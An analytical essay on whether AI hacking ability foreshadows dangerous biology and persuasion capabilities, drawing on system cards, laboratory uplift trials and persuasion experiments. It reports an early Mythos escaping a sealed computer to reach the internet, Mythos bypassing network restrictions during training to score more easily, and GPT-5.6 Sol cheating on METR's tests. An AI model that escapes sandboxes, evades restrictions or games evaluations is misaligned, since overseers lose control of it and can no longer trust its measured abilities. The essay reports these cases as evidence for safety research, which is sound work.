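An exploit, like a biology protocol, is a chain of steps that all have to work. Part of the jump in cyber may therefore come from steady improvement at individual steps, which eventually let the model complete whole chains. Biology could jump later in the same way, but the number of mistakes the model makes per protocol would then be a better warning than any cyber score.

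### AI research, persuasion and replication

Mythos's gains in AI research were closer to its gains in coding. It sped up a program that trains a language model by a factor of 52, compared with 34 for Opus 4.6. In another test run by outside partners, Mythos rediscovered four of the five insights behind an unpublished piece of machine-learning research, and Opus 4.6 rediscovered two. The testers said this task was unusually easy to check. Anthropic concluded that Mythos had not reached the company's threshold for automating AI research, though with less confidence than for any earlier model.

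Mythos had similar weaknesses in AI research and biology. Testers in AI research found that it judged the quality of its own ideas badly and drew overconfident conclusions. Biologists who probed it for dangerous knowledge found it excellent at summarising published work but poor at telling good plans from bad ones. The skills it was weak in are all hard for a program to grade, which is what one would expect if checkable skills advance first.

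The persuasion results come from a simulated social media platform, where the model had to run an influence campaign against moderators and opponents. Each score is the share of 70 criteria that a version of the model with reduced safety training met in a scenario. No real people took part, so the test measured whether Mythos could organise a campaign but not whether it could change anyone's mind. Anthropic judged that the model still needed substantial human direction for most steps.

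Anthropic's system card has no section on autonomous replication. The closest thing to a test was an incident in which a researcher's simulated user told an early version of Mythos to escape from a sealed computer. The model built a multi-step exploit and reached the open internet, but it did not show that it could access its own weights. Because the escape was itself an act of hacking, it isn't separate evidence that replication improved alongside cyber. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) rates the risk from misaligned behaviour by Mythos as very low but higher than for earlier models.

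### Whether general progress explains the pattern

General capability also rose unusually fast. Anthropic calculates its own version of Epoch's index of general capability from hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. By this measure, its models improved 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast in the period leading up to Mythos as before, depending on when that period is taken to start. The estimate is uncertain, partly because few benchmarks are hard enough to measure Mythos's capability precisely. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Mythos #3*, finds the speedup unsurprising because Mythos is larger than its predecessors.

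Claude Mythos's exceptional hacking ability arrived together with exceptional general capability, as one would expect if cyber is a coincident indicator rather than a leading one. But its extra skill at exploits came with no obvious extra skill in biology, where its gains look smaller than those in coding and on several general tests.

This may be partly because the biology tests were nearly saturated. On two long virology tasks, Opus 4.6 had already scored 0.79 and 0.91 out of 1, which left little room for improvement, and Mythos scored 0.81 and 0.94. But Mythos also improved only slightly on the difficult bioinformatics problems, where there was plenty of room. In another trial, ten biologists used Mythos to plan a catastrophic biological scenario, and expert graders judged the results similar to those from earlier models.

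Epoch AI found that an early version of Mythos was very close to GPT-5.5 in cyber, while the version that partners received in April was much stronger. Anthropic ran its biology trials on an early version too, and judged from automated tests that it was about as capable in biology as the final one. If the two early versions were similar, the last stage of training greatly improved hacking but hardly affected biology. This is only suggestive, because they may have come from different points in training.

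### GPT-5.6 Sol

Detecting a delay between cyber and biology requires looking at models released after Mythos. GPT-5.6 Sol is a useful one because it also broke the cyber trend. By July it could consistently take over AISI's simulated corporate network, according to Epoch AI.

Sol made a larger leap in biology than Mythos did. On 129 difficult problems in biological data analysis, GPT-5.4 passed 8.9 per cent, GPT-5.5 passed 12.0 per cent and Sol passed 28.7 per cent. The odds of success roughly tripled from GPT-5.5 to Sol.

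This is some of the better evidence that cyber leads biology. GPT-5.5 was ahead of the cyber trend in April but had improved only slightly on these problems, and Sol made the leap in biology about three months later. But Sol's cyber skill leapt at the same time, which would make cyber a coincident indicator rather than a leading one. OpenAI may also have trained Sol more heavily on this kind of analysis. Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic deliberately didn't train on cyber tasks, passed 16.0 per cent of the problems, more than GPT-5.5.

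Official risk ratings don't help settle whether other capabilities jumped along with cyber. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rates Sol "High" for cyber risk and for biological and chemical risk, but it rates Sol's two cheaper sister models the same way, so the ratings can't reveal a jump in Sol, the strongest of the three. None of the three reaches "High" in AI self-improvement.

METR's tests of Sol were also hard to interpret, because the model often tried to cheat. According to R&D World, Sol's time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted attempts with cheating as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust, but still concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research work. Sol, like Mythos, seems to have gained more in cyber than in software.

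Other biology results from the summer are impressive but can't be compared with those of earlier models. In Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* (2026), Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 designed proteins to attach to 15 targets and succeeded with 14. Between 22 and 35 per cent of the designs worked, compared with a typical 10 to 15 per cent. Because Opus 4.8 took part, this result doesn't show that biology skill depends on a leap in cyber capability.

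### The dispute over the cause

Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic "did not explicitly train" Mythos to hack and that the skill was a by-product of general improvement. Beren Millidge, who works on training language models, suspects that Anthropic did train it on cyber tasks, but he calls this view highly speculative and has no inside information.

His argument starts from the uneven scores. He says that larger models usually improve modestly at everything, while a spike in one skill usually means the developer trained for it. Hacking suits such training well, and Anthropic already had the necessary software from its work on coding agents. It could also have turned the hacking tests it had built for its safety checks into training tasks.

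Coding, mathematics and general capability all rose strongly, as we would expect if hacking ability was a by-product of broader progress. The Firefox result looks more like the spike Millidge describes, although tasks that require a long chain of steps can show a spike even without special training.

Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, is closer to a proper test. It surpassed Opus 4.8 at cyber tasks even though Anthropic did not specifically train it on them. Quartz (2026) reports that Opus 5 found flaws in 79.4 per cent of Anthropic's tests, compared with 80 per cent for Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. But it turned flaws into working exploits in only 4 challenges, while Mythos 5 did so in 13. General progress therefore seems enough for finding flaws but not for matching Mythos 5 at exploiting them.

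Targeted training or model size could explain the remaining gap. Anthropic called Mythos 5 the most capable model it had trained, and Mythos models are probably larger than Opus models. But the April version of Mythos Preview was much better at hacking than the early one. If both were the same size, something in the later training must have helped, though it could have been practice at coding rather than hacking.

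A middle possibility is that Mythos practised hacking during training without anyone assigning it, by breaking the restrictions around a task to find an easier way to score. It got around network restrictions to download useful data in about 0.01 per cent of its training episodes. In a run of 100 million episodes, that would be 10,000 times, and training would have rewarded many of them. Mythos may have repeated the same few tricks, in which case it learned little from them. But if the practice did help, Anthropic's statement could be accurate even though Mythos had a lot of it.

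If Anthropic's account is right, forecasters should expect stronger biology capabilities than they did before Mythos, although coding and mathematics scores would have justified the same change. Millidge's account implies that exploit scores mostly reflect which skills Anthropic chose to train.

Mythos can't settle the question, because Anthropic seems to have changed the model's size, data and training together. Other developers' models may provide a better test. Beren predicted that existing open-weight models could match Mythos at hacking by about spring 2027 if someone gave them similar cyber training. In July, Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.2, one of the best open-weight models, was still between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. If such a model catches up through cyber training alone, researchers can check whether its biology scores change too.

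## What experiments with people show in biology and persuasion

Anthropic's trials of Mythos went only as far as written protocols in biology and a simulated audience in persuasion, so they didn't measure the outcomes that matter most. Hacking is easier to test because the model does the damage itself, and testers can watch it attack a sealed network. Testing the other two properly takes volunteers, because the danger in biology depends on what a person can do in the laboratory with a model's help, and the danger in persuasion depends on how the model affects a person.

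### Writing a protocol and doing the work

The UK AI Security Institute asked non-experts to write a protocol for recovering a virus, which means producing live virus from its genetic material. Some used an advanced model and others had only the internet. Those with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). That would raise a success rate of 10 per cent to 34 per cent, or a rate of 30 per cent to 67 per cent. The models dated from October 2025 or earlier.

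Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested novices on hands-on laboratory work in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory practice. Participants came to a laboratory four hours a day, five days a week, for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. A random half could use the internet and any current model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The other half had the internet without AI. The main models were Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 became available in the last few weeks.

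Participants received goals but no instructions, so they had to work out which methods and materials to use. They could try as often as they liked. Three of the five tasks formed the core of the trial: keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus commonly used as a laboratory tool. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from, and Hong and colleagues had registered their main question in advance.

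Four of the 77 people with access to AI models completed all three core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without access (6.6 per cent). Access had no detectable effect on whether people completed all three.

The models do seem to have helped people make progress. About 69 per cent of the model group succeeded at the cell task, compared with 55 per cent of the internet group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The model group also succeeded about six days sooner on average. Hong and colleagues tracked 22 stages across the tasks, and more people in the model group reached 21 of them. When they pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that a model makes success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

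The Frontier Model Forum and Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that works on preventing pandemics, helped fund this trial. The forum's members include companies whose models were tested, but the funders had no authority over the design. An announcement in the forum's *Latest from the FMF* describes a large laboratory study with the same two funders and much the same design. This is almost certainly the same trial, so the announcement shouldn't count as separate evidence.

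### Why models helped on paper but not in the laboratory

The laboratory trial was too small to settle much. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 per cent. The actual rates were much lower, which left only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

Still, chance alone probably doesn't explain the gap between the two results. If models had raised the odds of completing the core tasks 4.7-fold, as they did for writing a protocol, about 19 of the 77 people would have finished instead of four. Even a 2.8-fold increase, the bottom of AISI's interval, would have meant about 13.

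One reason for the gap is that people had to succeed at every task to finish. If models raised success at the cell task from 55 to 69 per cent and changed nothing else, the share of people who finish everything would rise by a quarter. That is about one extra person in a group of 77, which no trial of this size could detect.

*Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a November 2026 reanalysis by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans for SecureBio and RAND, found that the models had often given wrong advice. Many people had blamed poor hands-on skill instead, and the original analysis of the DNA task seemed to support them. The task began with choosing the right pieces from a collection, which needed no laboratory skill. According to that analysis, 56 of the 60 people in the model group who asked for materials asked for the right ones, but only 12 of them went on to make the correct product.

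Rodriguez and colleagues then read the participants' notebooks. Many people had asked for a mix of right and wrong pieces and then used the wrong ones. In their last attempt, 27 of the 60 used the wrong pieces and another four used the wrong method. Of the remaining 29, who could have succeeded, 12 did. This makes the success rate for the hands-on part as high as 41 per cent, compared with the 21 per cent implied by the original figures.

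The 41 per cent is a generous estimate, because people who chose the right pieces may also have been more careful at the bench. But if everyone who asked for materials had received correct advice and succeeded at that rate, about 25 people would have made the product instead of 12. Choosing pieces of DNA is also the kind of task a program can check, and by early 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 was getting perfect scores on a similar one. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled the participants and cope better with badly written questions.

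The novices may also have got less help from the models than experts would have. Forty per cent of the model group never uploaded a picture, although a photograph is often the best way for a beginner to describe a failed experiment. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. Over the eight weeks, participants with models came to see them as less helpful, while those without models grew more convinced that having them would help.

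It isn't clear that using a model more would have helped. Hong and colleagues found no sign that participants who used models more did better at the cell task. AISI says that in its laboratory studies, novices who consulted the model more were more likely to succeed, but that may be because keen participants both ask more questions and work harder.

Biologists call know-how that comes only from practice "tacit knowledge", and often treat it as a barrier to misuse. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak argue that this barrier is weak because the simplest routes to harm need only basic laboratory skills. The trial partly supports them, since more than half of the novices kept cells alive with only the internet to help them, a task thought to depend heavily on tacit knowledge. But hardly anyone in either group finished all three core tasks, even with the equipment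 and materials provided, so inexperience was still a considerable obstacle in 2025.

### Test scores as a guide to what people can do

The trial also tested how well people can predict uplift from what they know about models. While it was under way, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 forecasters with strong track records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to guess the outcome. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median guess was 12 per cent success without models and 27 per cent with them. The virologists, who knew the work best, were furthest off, guessing 30 per cent without models and 40 per cent with them.

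Access to OpenAI's o3 made no detectable difference to how many of the trial's participants finished, although they had good reason to expect more from it. One of the trial's organisers points out in a piece for METR (2026) that o3 had outscored 94 per cent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities.

The trial weakens the case for cyber capability as a leading indicator of biological danger. It shows that even biology scores are poor predictors of what a novice can do in a laboratory. A cyber score is less direct, since it would have to predict the biology score first. It could do better only if it measured something that written biology questions miss, such as the ability to keep a long project on track.

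The forecasters expect slow progress. After learning the results, they predicted that 7 per cent of people with models would succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11 per cent in 2030. These figures may be too low, because the forecasters gave them before the reanalysis showed how many of the failures came from bad advice, which developers can fix faster than they can fix clumsiness.

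Nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models. The closest is Anthropic's written exercise with Mythos, but the participants had doctorates and did no lab work in the exercise, so it provides little evidence about how novices would perform in a lab.

### What makes a model persuasive

Experiments on persuasion are larger and cheaper because the volunteers only have to chat. In the largest, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. AISI ran the study with several universities, and *Science* later published it. Participants rated how much they agreed with a statement, on a scale from 0 to 100, before and after the model tried to change their minds. The effect is the difference in average final rating between these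 participants and a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

A conversation with the model typically lasted nine minutes and moved opinion by roughly ten points. It was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a written message by the same model. About two-fifths of the effect remained a month later.

Hackenburg and colleagues then varied the models and their instructions to find out what made the difference:

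| Change | Extra effect, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much training compute | 1.59 |
| A later version of GPT-4o, of about the same size | 3.50 |
| Choosing replies with a persuasion predictor, open-weight models | 2.32 |
| Choosing replies with a persuasion predictor, developers' finished models | 0.63 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Giving the model personal data about the participant | 0.43 |

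The gain in the second row comes from post-training, the stage at which developers shape a model's behaviour after it has learned to predict text. The two versions of GPT-4o came out seven months apart and differed mainly in this stage. Each tenfold increase in compute adds 1.59 points, so a developer would need about 160 times the compute to get the same gain from size alone.

A model that predicts persuasion might substitute for an exact check and let developers train persuasion as they train hacking. Hackenburg and colleagues collected 56,283 conversations and trained a model to predict how much each reply would change the listener's opinion. For each turn, the persuading model wrote at least twelve replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the persuasive effect of a small model that can run on a laptop from about six points to nine, level with the earlier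 version of GPT-4o. Training the small model to imitate 9,000 successful conversations made no significant difference.

Post-training raised persuasion by up to 51 per cent and the best instructions by 27 per cent, each relative to its own starting point. The figures are therefore not shares of a single total.

### Whether persuasion follows general capability

In the same study, Hackenburg and colleagues gave open-weight models of different sizes identical post-training and found that ten times as much compute added 1.83 points, so capability helps. Among models whose developers had done their own post-training, it added only 0.32 points, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85. GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 were probably much larger than GPT-4o, yet both persuaded fewer people than the later version of GPT-4o. AISI's trends report says that persuasiveness rises with scale for both kinds of model, but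 the second estimate doesn't support that claim for models post-trained by their developers.

Liu and colleagues describe an earlier experiment at their laboratory that suggests the opposite. On nine controversial topics, more capable models were much better at shifting opinions, and models that reason at length did best. However, the most capable models have usually also had the most post-training, so a simple correlation can't separate the effects of the two.

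*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports experiments that tested seven newer models on 19,145 people in August and November 2025. The topics were the American minimum wage and university fees for illegal immigrants. All four models in the August experiment were more persuasive than a human campaign advertisement on immigration, which an older model in a similar experiment had only matched.

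Chen and colleagues conclude that gains in general capability are making models substantially more persuasive. Their results don't show this directly, because the two experiments differed. In August the models always argued against a higher minimum wage, while in November they argued against whatever the participant believed. But Grok 4 was tested in both experiments, so we can compare the other models with it. For each model, the table shows how many more people in a hundred took its side on the minimum wage than in the control group, and how that result compares with Grok 4's.

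| Developer | August 2025 | November 2025 | August, relative to Grok 4 | November, relative to Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 15.9 (Claude Sonnet 4) | 16.7 (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 1.25 | 1.56 |
| Google | 14.1 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 13.6 (Gemini 3) | 1.11 | 1.27 |
| OpenAI | 11.7 (GPT-4.1) | 14.5 (GPT-5) | 0.92 | 1.36 |
| xAI | 12.7 (Grok 4) | 10.7 (Grok 4) | 1 | 1 |

Measured this way, all three developers' newer models were more persuasive than their older ones. That is some evidence that persuasiveness rose across generations, but it isn't strong, because chance could explain any one of the three changes and all three depend on the same low score for Grok 4 in November.

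Grok 4's results count against a close link between persuasiveness and general capability. When it came out in July 2025, xAI reported that it had scored 50.7 per cent on a very hard test of expert knowledge, about twice the score of OpenAI's o3. Yet it was the weakest persuader in most of these comparisons, while the Claude models were the strongest.

Telling models to use facts and evidence made Claude and Grok somewhat more persuasive but cut GPT-5's persuasive effect by almost half. A model's persuasiveness thus depends on details of its training that neither a general index nor a cyber score would reflect.

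### Models against skilled human persuaders

By 2026, models could beat very good human persuaders in text conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with ordinary people, winners of a persuasion tournament, professional fundraisers and elite debaters, including four world champions. The models ranged from ChatGPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The debaters chose the issues, had 21 days to prepare and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

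Ordinary people shifted opinion by 4.7 points, fundraisers by 6.9, tournament winners by 7.2 and debaters by 8.3, while the models shifted it by 13 to 14. After the debaters spent eight hours practising against the AI and studying what it would have said in their place, their effect rose to 9.7 points. None of the 275 human persuaders had an estimated effect as large as the models' average.

The models were more persuasive than the coached debaters because they wrote more, and faster. A debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while a model produced 294 words almost at once. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the models write replies about as long as a debater's, and just as slowly, the models lost their lead, and the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones.

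Chen and colleagues, however, found that conversations with more sources and numbers were no more persuasive than others. They compared conversations after the fact, so a model may have cited more statistics when a listener was already resisting. The experiment that slowed the models down was randomised and is better evidence, though it changed speed, length and content at the same time.

If volume is the main advantage, much of AI's lead over human experts comes from writing faster than people, which models could do long before they could break into a corporate network. A leap in hacking would then be little evidence about persuasion, since learning to exploit a browser doesn't make a model write faster or listeners easier to convince.

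Persuasiveness also looks flat over time. The most persuasive model in the 2025 study moved opinion by 11.8 points, only a little less than the 2026 models did, even though the 2026 models always used the instructions that had worked best in 2025 and argued for positions that the debaters had picked as easy to defend. The issues differed, so the comparison is rough, but persuasiveness evidently did not multiply in a year as cyber time horizons did. None of these experiments included Mythos, so they can't show whether its persuasiveness jumped.

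Other experiments measured people's actions rather than their opinions. In one, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) describes experiments in which models, including Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, got British adults to sign real petitions under their own names. But according to Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, earlier work found that a conversation's effect on opinions can be unrelated to its effect on actions. If a model's effect on opinions can fail to predict its effect on actions, its hacking score is unlikely to predict both.

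The effects also fade. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues recontacted participants five to ten months later, the models' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and neither was any effect on donations. The participants were also paid to chat, and few voters would spend 14 minutes talking to a campaign's chatbot.

Most of this persuasion research concerns politics in Britain and America. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) extends it to finance and health and to people in India, and also measures how often a model tries to manipulate people. How often it tries depends on how its developer trains it to behave, so the rate could fall even as the model gets better at persuasion.

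### How late the results arrive

Experiments with people take much longer to produce results than automated tests do. The times in the table run from the release of the newest model in each experiment or, for the laboratory trial, the newest model participants had when it began.

| Experiment | Newest model | Results published | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory trial, Hong and colleagues | Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | February 2026 | 9 months |
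| Persuasion, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) | GPT-4o, March 2025 version | July 2025 | 4 months |
| Persuasion, Chen and colleagues | Gemini 3, November 2025 | March 2026 | 4 months |
| Expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) | GPT-5.4, March 2026 | June 2026 | 3 months |

These delays can make cyber look like a leading indicator when it isn't one. If we date each capability by when results came out, then

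apparent lag = true lag + (delay for biology − delay for cyber)

Anthropic published Mythos's hacking results when it announced the model, with almost no delay. If Mythos improved novices' laboratory work as much as it improved hacking, there would be no real lag between the two capabilities. But if the laboratory trial took nine months to come out, cyber would appear to be nine months ahead. On that schedule, the laboratory results for Mythos would arrive around January 2027.

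Even with more frequent trials, results would still come long after a model's release. The organiser writing for METR says that four people worked on the laboratory trial for more than a year, and that four new frontier models came out while it was running. He proposes holding such trials twice a year, which would make the average wait between a model's release and the next trial three months. With two months of laboratory work and the six months that Hong and colleagues needed to publish, the total delay would average eleven months. Security review can lengthen this delay, because the Frontier Model Forum lets an independent board decide when, and whether, the results are published.

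Small trials also detect changes late. With about 75 people in each group, researchers have a good chance of detecting a rise in success from 5 to 20 per cent, but they would need about 430 in each group to have the same chance of detecting a rise from 5 to 10 per cent. The first model that helps novices could therefore be replaced by a newer one before any trial finds a significant effect.

Late measurement doesn't explain everything. Models outperformed AISI's experts on written biology questions in early 2024, but models from mid-2025 still didn't help more novices complete the laboratory tasks. Slow publication can't have caused that gap of more than a year, because it is measured between the models' dates. In persuasion, the delay is only three or four months, too short to hide several years of rapid growth.

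A single trial could distinguish a true lag from a late measurement. Researchers could give one group a mid-2025 model, a second group a current model and a third only the internet. This shouldn't cost much more than an ordinary trial, because most of the laboratory trial's $1.9 million cost was fixed and, according to the METR piece, adding another model is straightforward. If only the current model helped, we could date the change to the period between the two models' releases, even if the results took a long time to publish.

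## The order in which companies declared safety thresholds

Companies can't wait nine months for a laboratory trial before releasing a model, so they have to choose safeguards using the evidence they have. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish many of these choices in their safety frameworks and in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic and OpenAI both tightened their safeguards for biology many months before they took a comparable step for cyber, but Google DeepMind's first warning was for cyber.

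### The dated record

Each company has its own terms. Anthropic groups its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, and the third, ASL-3, adds stronger protection against misuse and against theft of a model's weights. OpenAI rates a model "High" in a field when it thinks the model needs extra safeguards there. Google DeepMind sets Critical Capability Levels, with alert thresholds below them. Anthropic and Google DeepMind assess biological threats together with chemical, radiological and nuclear ones (CBRN), while OpenAI pairs biology with chemistry.

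| Date | Model | Field | Decision | Stated basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2025 | Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | Cyber | Reached the alert threshold but not the critical level | Hacking tests |
| May 2025 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 | CBRN | Released under ASL-3 | Precaution |
| July 2025 | OpenAI's ChatGPT agent | Biology and chemistry | Treated as High | Precaution |
| August 2025 | Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | CBRN | Reached the alert threshold; Google at first could not rule out the critical level | Tests, then further analysis |
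| February 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex | Cyber | Treated as High | Precaution, after the model passed three screening tests |
| April 2026 | Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview | Cyber | Withheld from general release | Hacking tests |
| November 2026 | Anthropic's models in general | AI research | Met the threshold for AI-accelerated progress | Expected progress |

OpenAI declared a threshold for biology nearly seven months before it declared one for cyber, and Anthropic did so about eleven months before. Google issued its cyber alert roughly three months before its biology alert. A leading indicator needs a fairly stable lag, but even the order differs between these companies.

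The comparison is rough because these are different kinds of decision. When Anthropic introduced ASL-3, its measures against misuse covered only CBRN weapons, so withholding Mythos was not quite the cyber equivalent of its decision on Opus 4. Google's order also depends on which threshold is used. Cyber reached the alert threshold first, but biology was the first field in which Google couldn't rule out the critical level. Google later ruled it out, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). In cyber, Gemini 3 Pro reached only the alert threshold, and ConductAtlas, a site that tracks company documents, reports the same for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

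Google's alerts are meant to be leading indicators, each for its own field. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) explains that the company sets them far enough below the critical levels that, if a model stays under the alert threshold, no model developed before the next round of tests should reach the critical level. Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed under the alert threshold in biology. A few months later, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think passed it, and Google couldn't immediately say whether the model was below the critical level. The warning therefore nearly coincided with the event it was meant to precede. If biology tests can give so little warning of a biology threshold, it would be surprising if hacking tests gave more warning of it.

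### Precaution and evidence

Few of these decisions amount to a finding that a model was dangerous. Anthropic had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 needed ASL-3 when it released the model. Its policy requires the stronger safeguards if a model crosses a threshold or if the company can't yet show that the model is far enough below it. Anthropic had shown this for Claude 3.7 Sonnet a few months earlier. It also wanted to practise running the safeguards before it needed them, and it kept the option of removing them later.

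When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it also released the less capable Sonnet 4 under its ordinary safety level, ASL-2. Sonnet 4 was one of the models that later beat the median biologist on all three tasks in *ABC-Bench*, so a model released under ASL-2 could evidently do a good deal of biology.

OpenAI was equally tentative when it rated ChatGPT Agent High in biology. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) says the company had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, which is its definition of High in that field. Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* confirms that this was the company's first High rating in biology. OpenAI said the same about its evidence when it rated GPT-5 High a few weeks later. In *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that also works on biosecurity, praised the ChatGPT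 Agent rating because OpenAI had not waited for proof.

OpenAI's later tests show that a model can be rated High without clearly matching experts. In February 2026, every model OpenAI compared still scored below the median expert's 42 per cent on 108 open-ended questions about fixing faulty laboratory protocols. The models did beat the median expert on a set of virology questions, but that expert scored only 22.1 per cent. When OpenAI decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, it counts refusals as correct answers so that they don't hide a capability. This is sensible for safety, but it makes an early declaration more likely in a field where models often refuse.

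OpenAI waited longer in cyber. In November 2025 it called GPT-5.1-Codex-Max very capable but did not rate it High, though it expected models to reach that level soon. It didn't rate GPT-5.2-Codex High either, because the model's attacks weren't consistent enough. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes the test that the next model passed, which consists of three evaluations covering professional hacking challenges, real flaws in web applications, and attacks on simulated networks. OpenAI considers passing all three necessary but not sufficient for High capability.

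GPT-5.3-Codex improved little on GPT-5.2-Codex in two of the three tests. It did no better on the hacking challenges, and on the web applications it scored 90 per cent to its predecessor's 87. That is a difference of about three attempts out of 102 (34 applications with three attempts at each), which could easily be chance. The models may have differed more clearly on the simulated networks. Still, the date of the declaration probably reflects where OpenAI set its threshold more than any leap in capability in February 2026.

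An outside test supports this. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* describes the High rating as a conservative posture and reports that GPT-5.3-Codex did well on narrower tasks but completed none of Irregular's long attack scenarios. The public announcement left out much of this caution. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that it was the first model that "hits 'high' for cybersecurity". Anyone who dates the capability from his post will treat a failure to rule it out as a finding that the model had it.

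In its November 2025 decision on Gemini 3 Pro, Google considered unusually direct evidence, the preliminary results of a laboratory trial of novices. This was probably the trial that Hong and colleagues published three months later. Companies can therefore sometimes see experimental results before the public does, though these results were for an older Gemini model.

In an amended securities filing of November 2026, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress in AI research. It based this on the progress it expected from future models and its overall pace, rather than on anything it had observed in current models. Its policy allows this because the threshold covers expected as well as observed acceleration. The other two companies had not made a similar declaration by the summer and autumn of 2026. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 below High in AI self-improvement, and Google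 DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although AI is automating parts of the work. Anthropic may be ahead of the other two, or it may be the only one that counts expected acceleration toward its threshold.

### Why caution comes earlier in biology

A company that strengthens its safeguards as a precaution is weighing their cost against the harm they might prevent. Suppose *p* is the chance that a model has crossed a dangerous threshold, *L* is the expected loss if it has and the company does nothing, and *K* is the cost of the safeguards. If the safeguards would prevent the loss, it makes sense to add them when

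p · L > K, or p > K / L

In an invented example, safeguards cost 1 unit in either field, and the loss without them would be 10 units in cyber and 1,000 in biology. The company should act once the chance of that loss exceeds 10 per cent in cyber, but 0.1 per cent in biology. If both chances start at the same low level and grow tenfold each year, the company will declare the biology threshold two years before the cyber threshold, even though the two capabilities were equally advanced throughout.

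Real companies don't publish such numbers, but they have several reasons to act this way. An engineered pandemic could kill enormous numbers of people and couldn't be undone, while an organisation can usually recover from a break-in. Safeguards are also more disruptive in cyber. Defenders need the same skills as attackers, and OpenAI wants defenders to get them as easily as possible. Blocking questions about dangerous pathogens probably inconveniences far fewer customers than blocking questions about software flaws.

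Uncertainty is also greater in biology than in cyber. To set its cyber threshold, Google studied more than ten of the most damaging attacks of the last fifteen years and asked specialists what each phase had cost the attackers. It has no comparable history for CBRN and describes its estimates of harm there as highly uncertain. This uncertainty makes it harder for a company to rule out a dangerous capability.

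OpenAI's thresholds for High capability also measure different things in the two fields. The biology threshold is meaningful help to a novice, while the cyber threshold requires a model to automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or to automate finding and exploiting important flaws. If OpenAI had used the novice standard in both fields, it might have declared High capability in cyber considerably earlier. We would therefore expect cautious companies to declare biology first even if cyber capability had come first.

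### A snapshot from March 2025

Anthropic's *Progress from our Frontier Red Team*, published on 19 March 2025, before most of these declarations, describes models as near or above undergraduate level in cybersecurity and near or above expert level in their knowledge of some areas of biology. These two assessments are easier to compare than the declarations because they come from the same company on the same day.

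Claude had gone from high-school to undergraduate level in cybersecurity in a year. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about a third of the challenges in CyBench within five attempts, up from about 5 per cent for Anthropic's best model a year earlier. Claude 3.7 Sonnet still struggled to reverse-engineer programs to find flaws. On a simulated network of about fifty computers, models couldn't complete an attack by themselves, but they replicated a known large-scale theft of personal data when they used software tools that researchers had built for such attacks.

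In biology, Claude had gone in a year from scoring below world-class virologists to scoring comfortably above them on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. It also beat experts at planning how to clone DNA, but did worse than them at reading scientific figures. In a small study where novices planned how to acquire a biological weapon, access to the model helped somewhat, but even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail.

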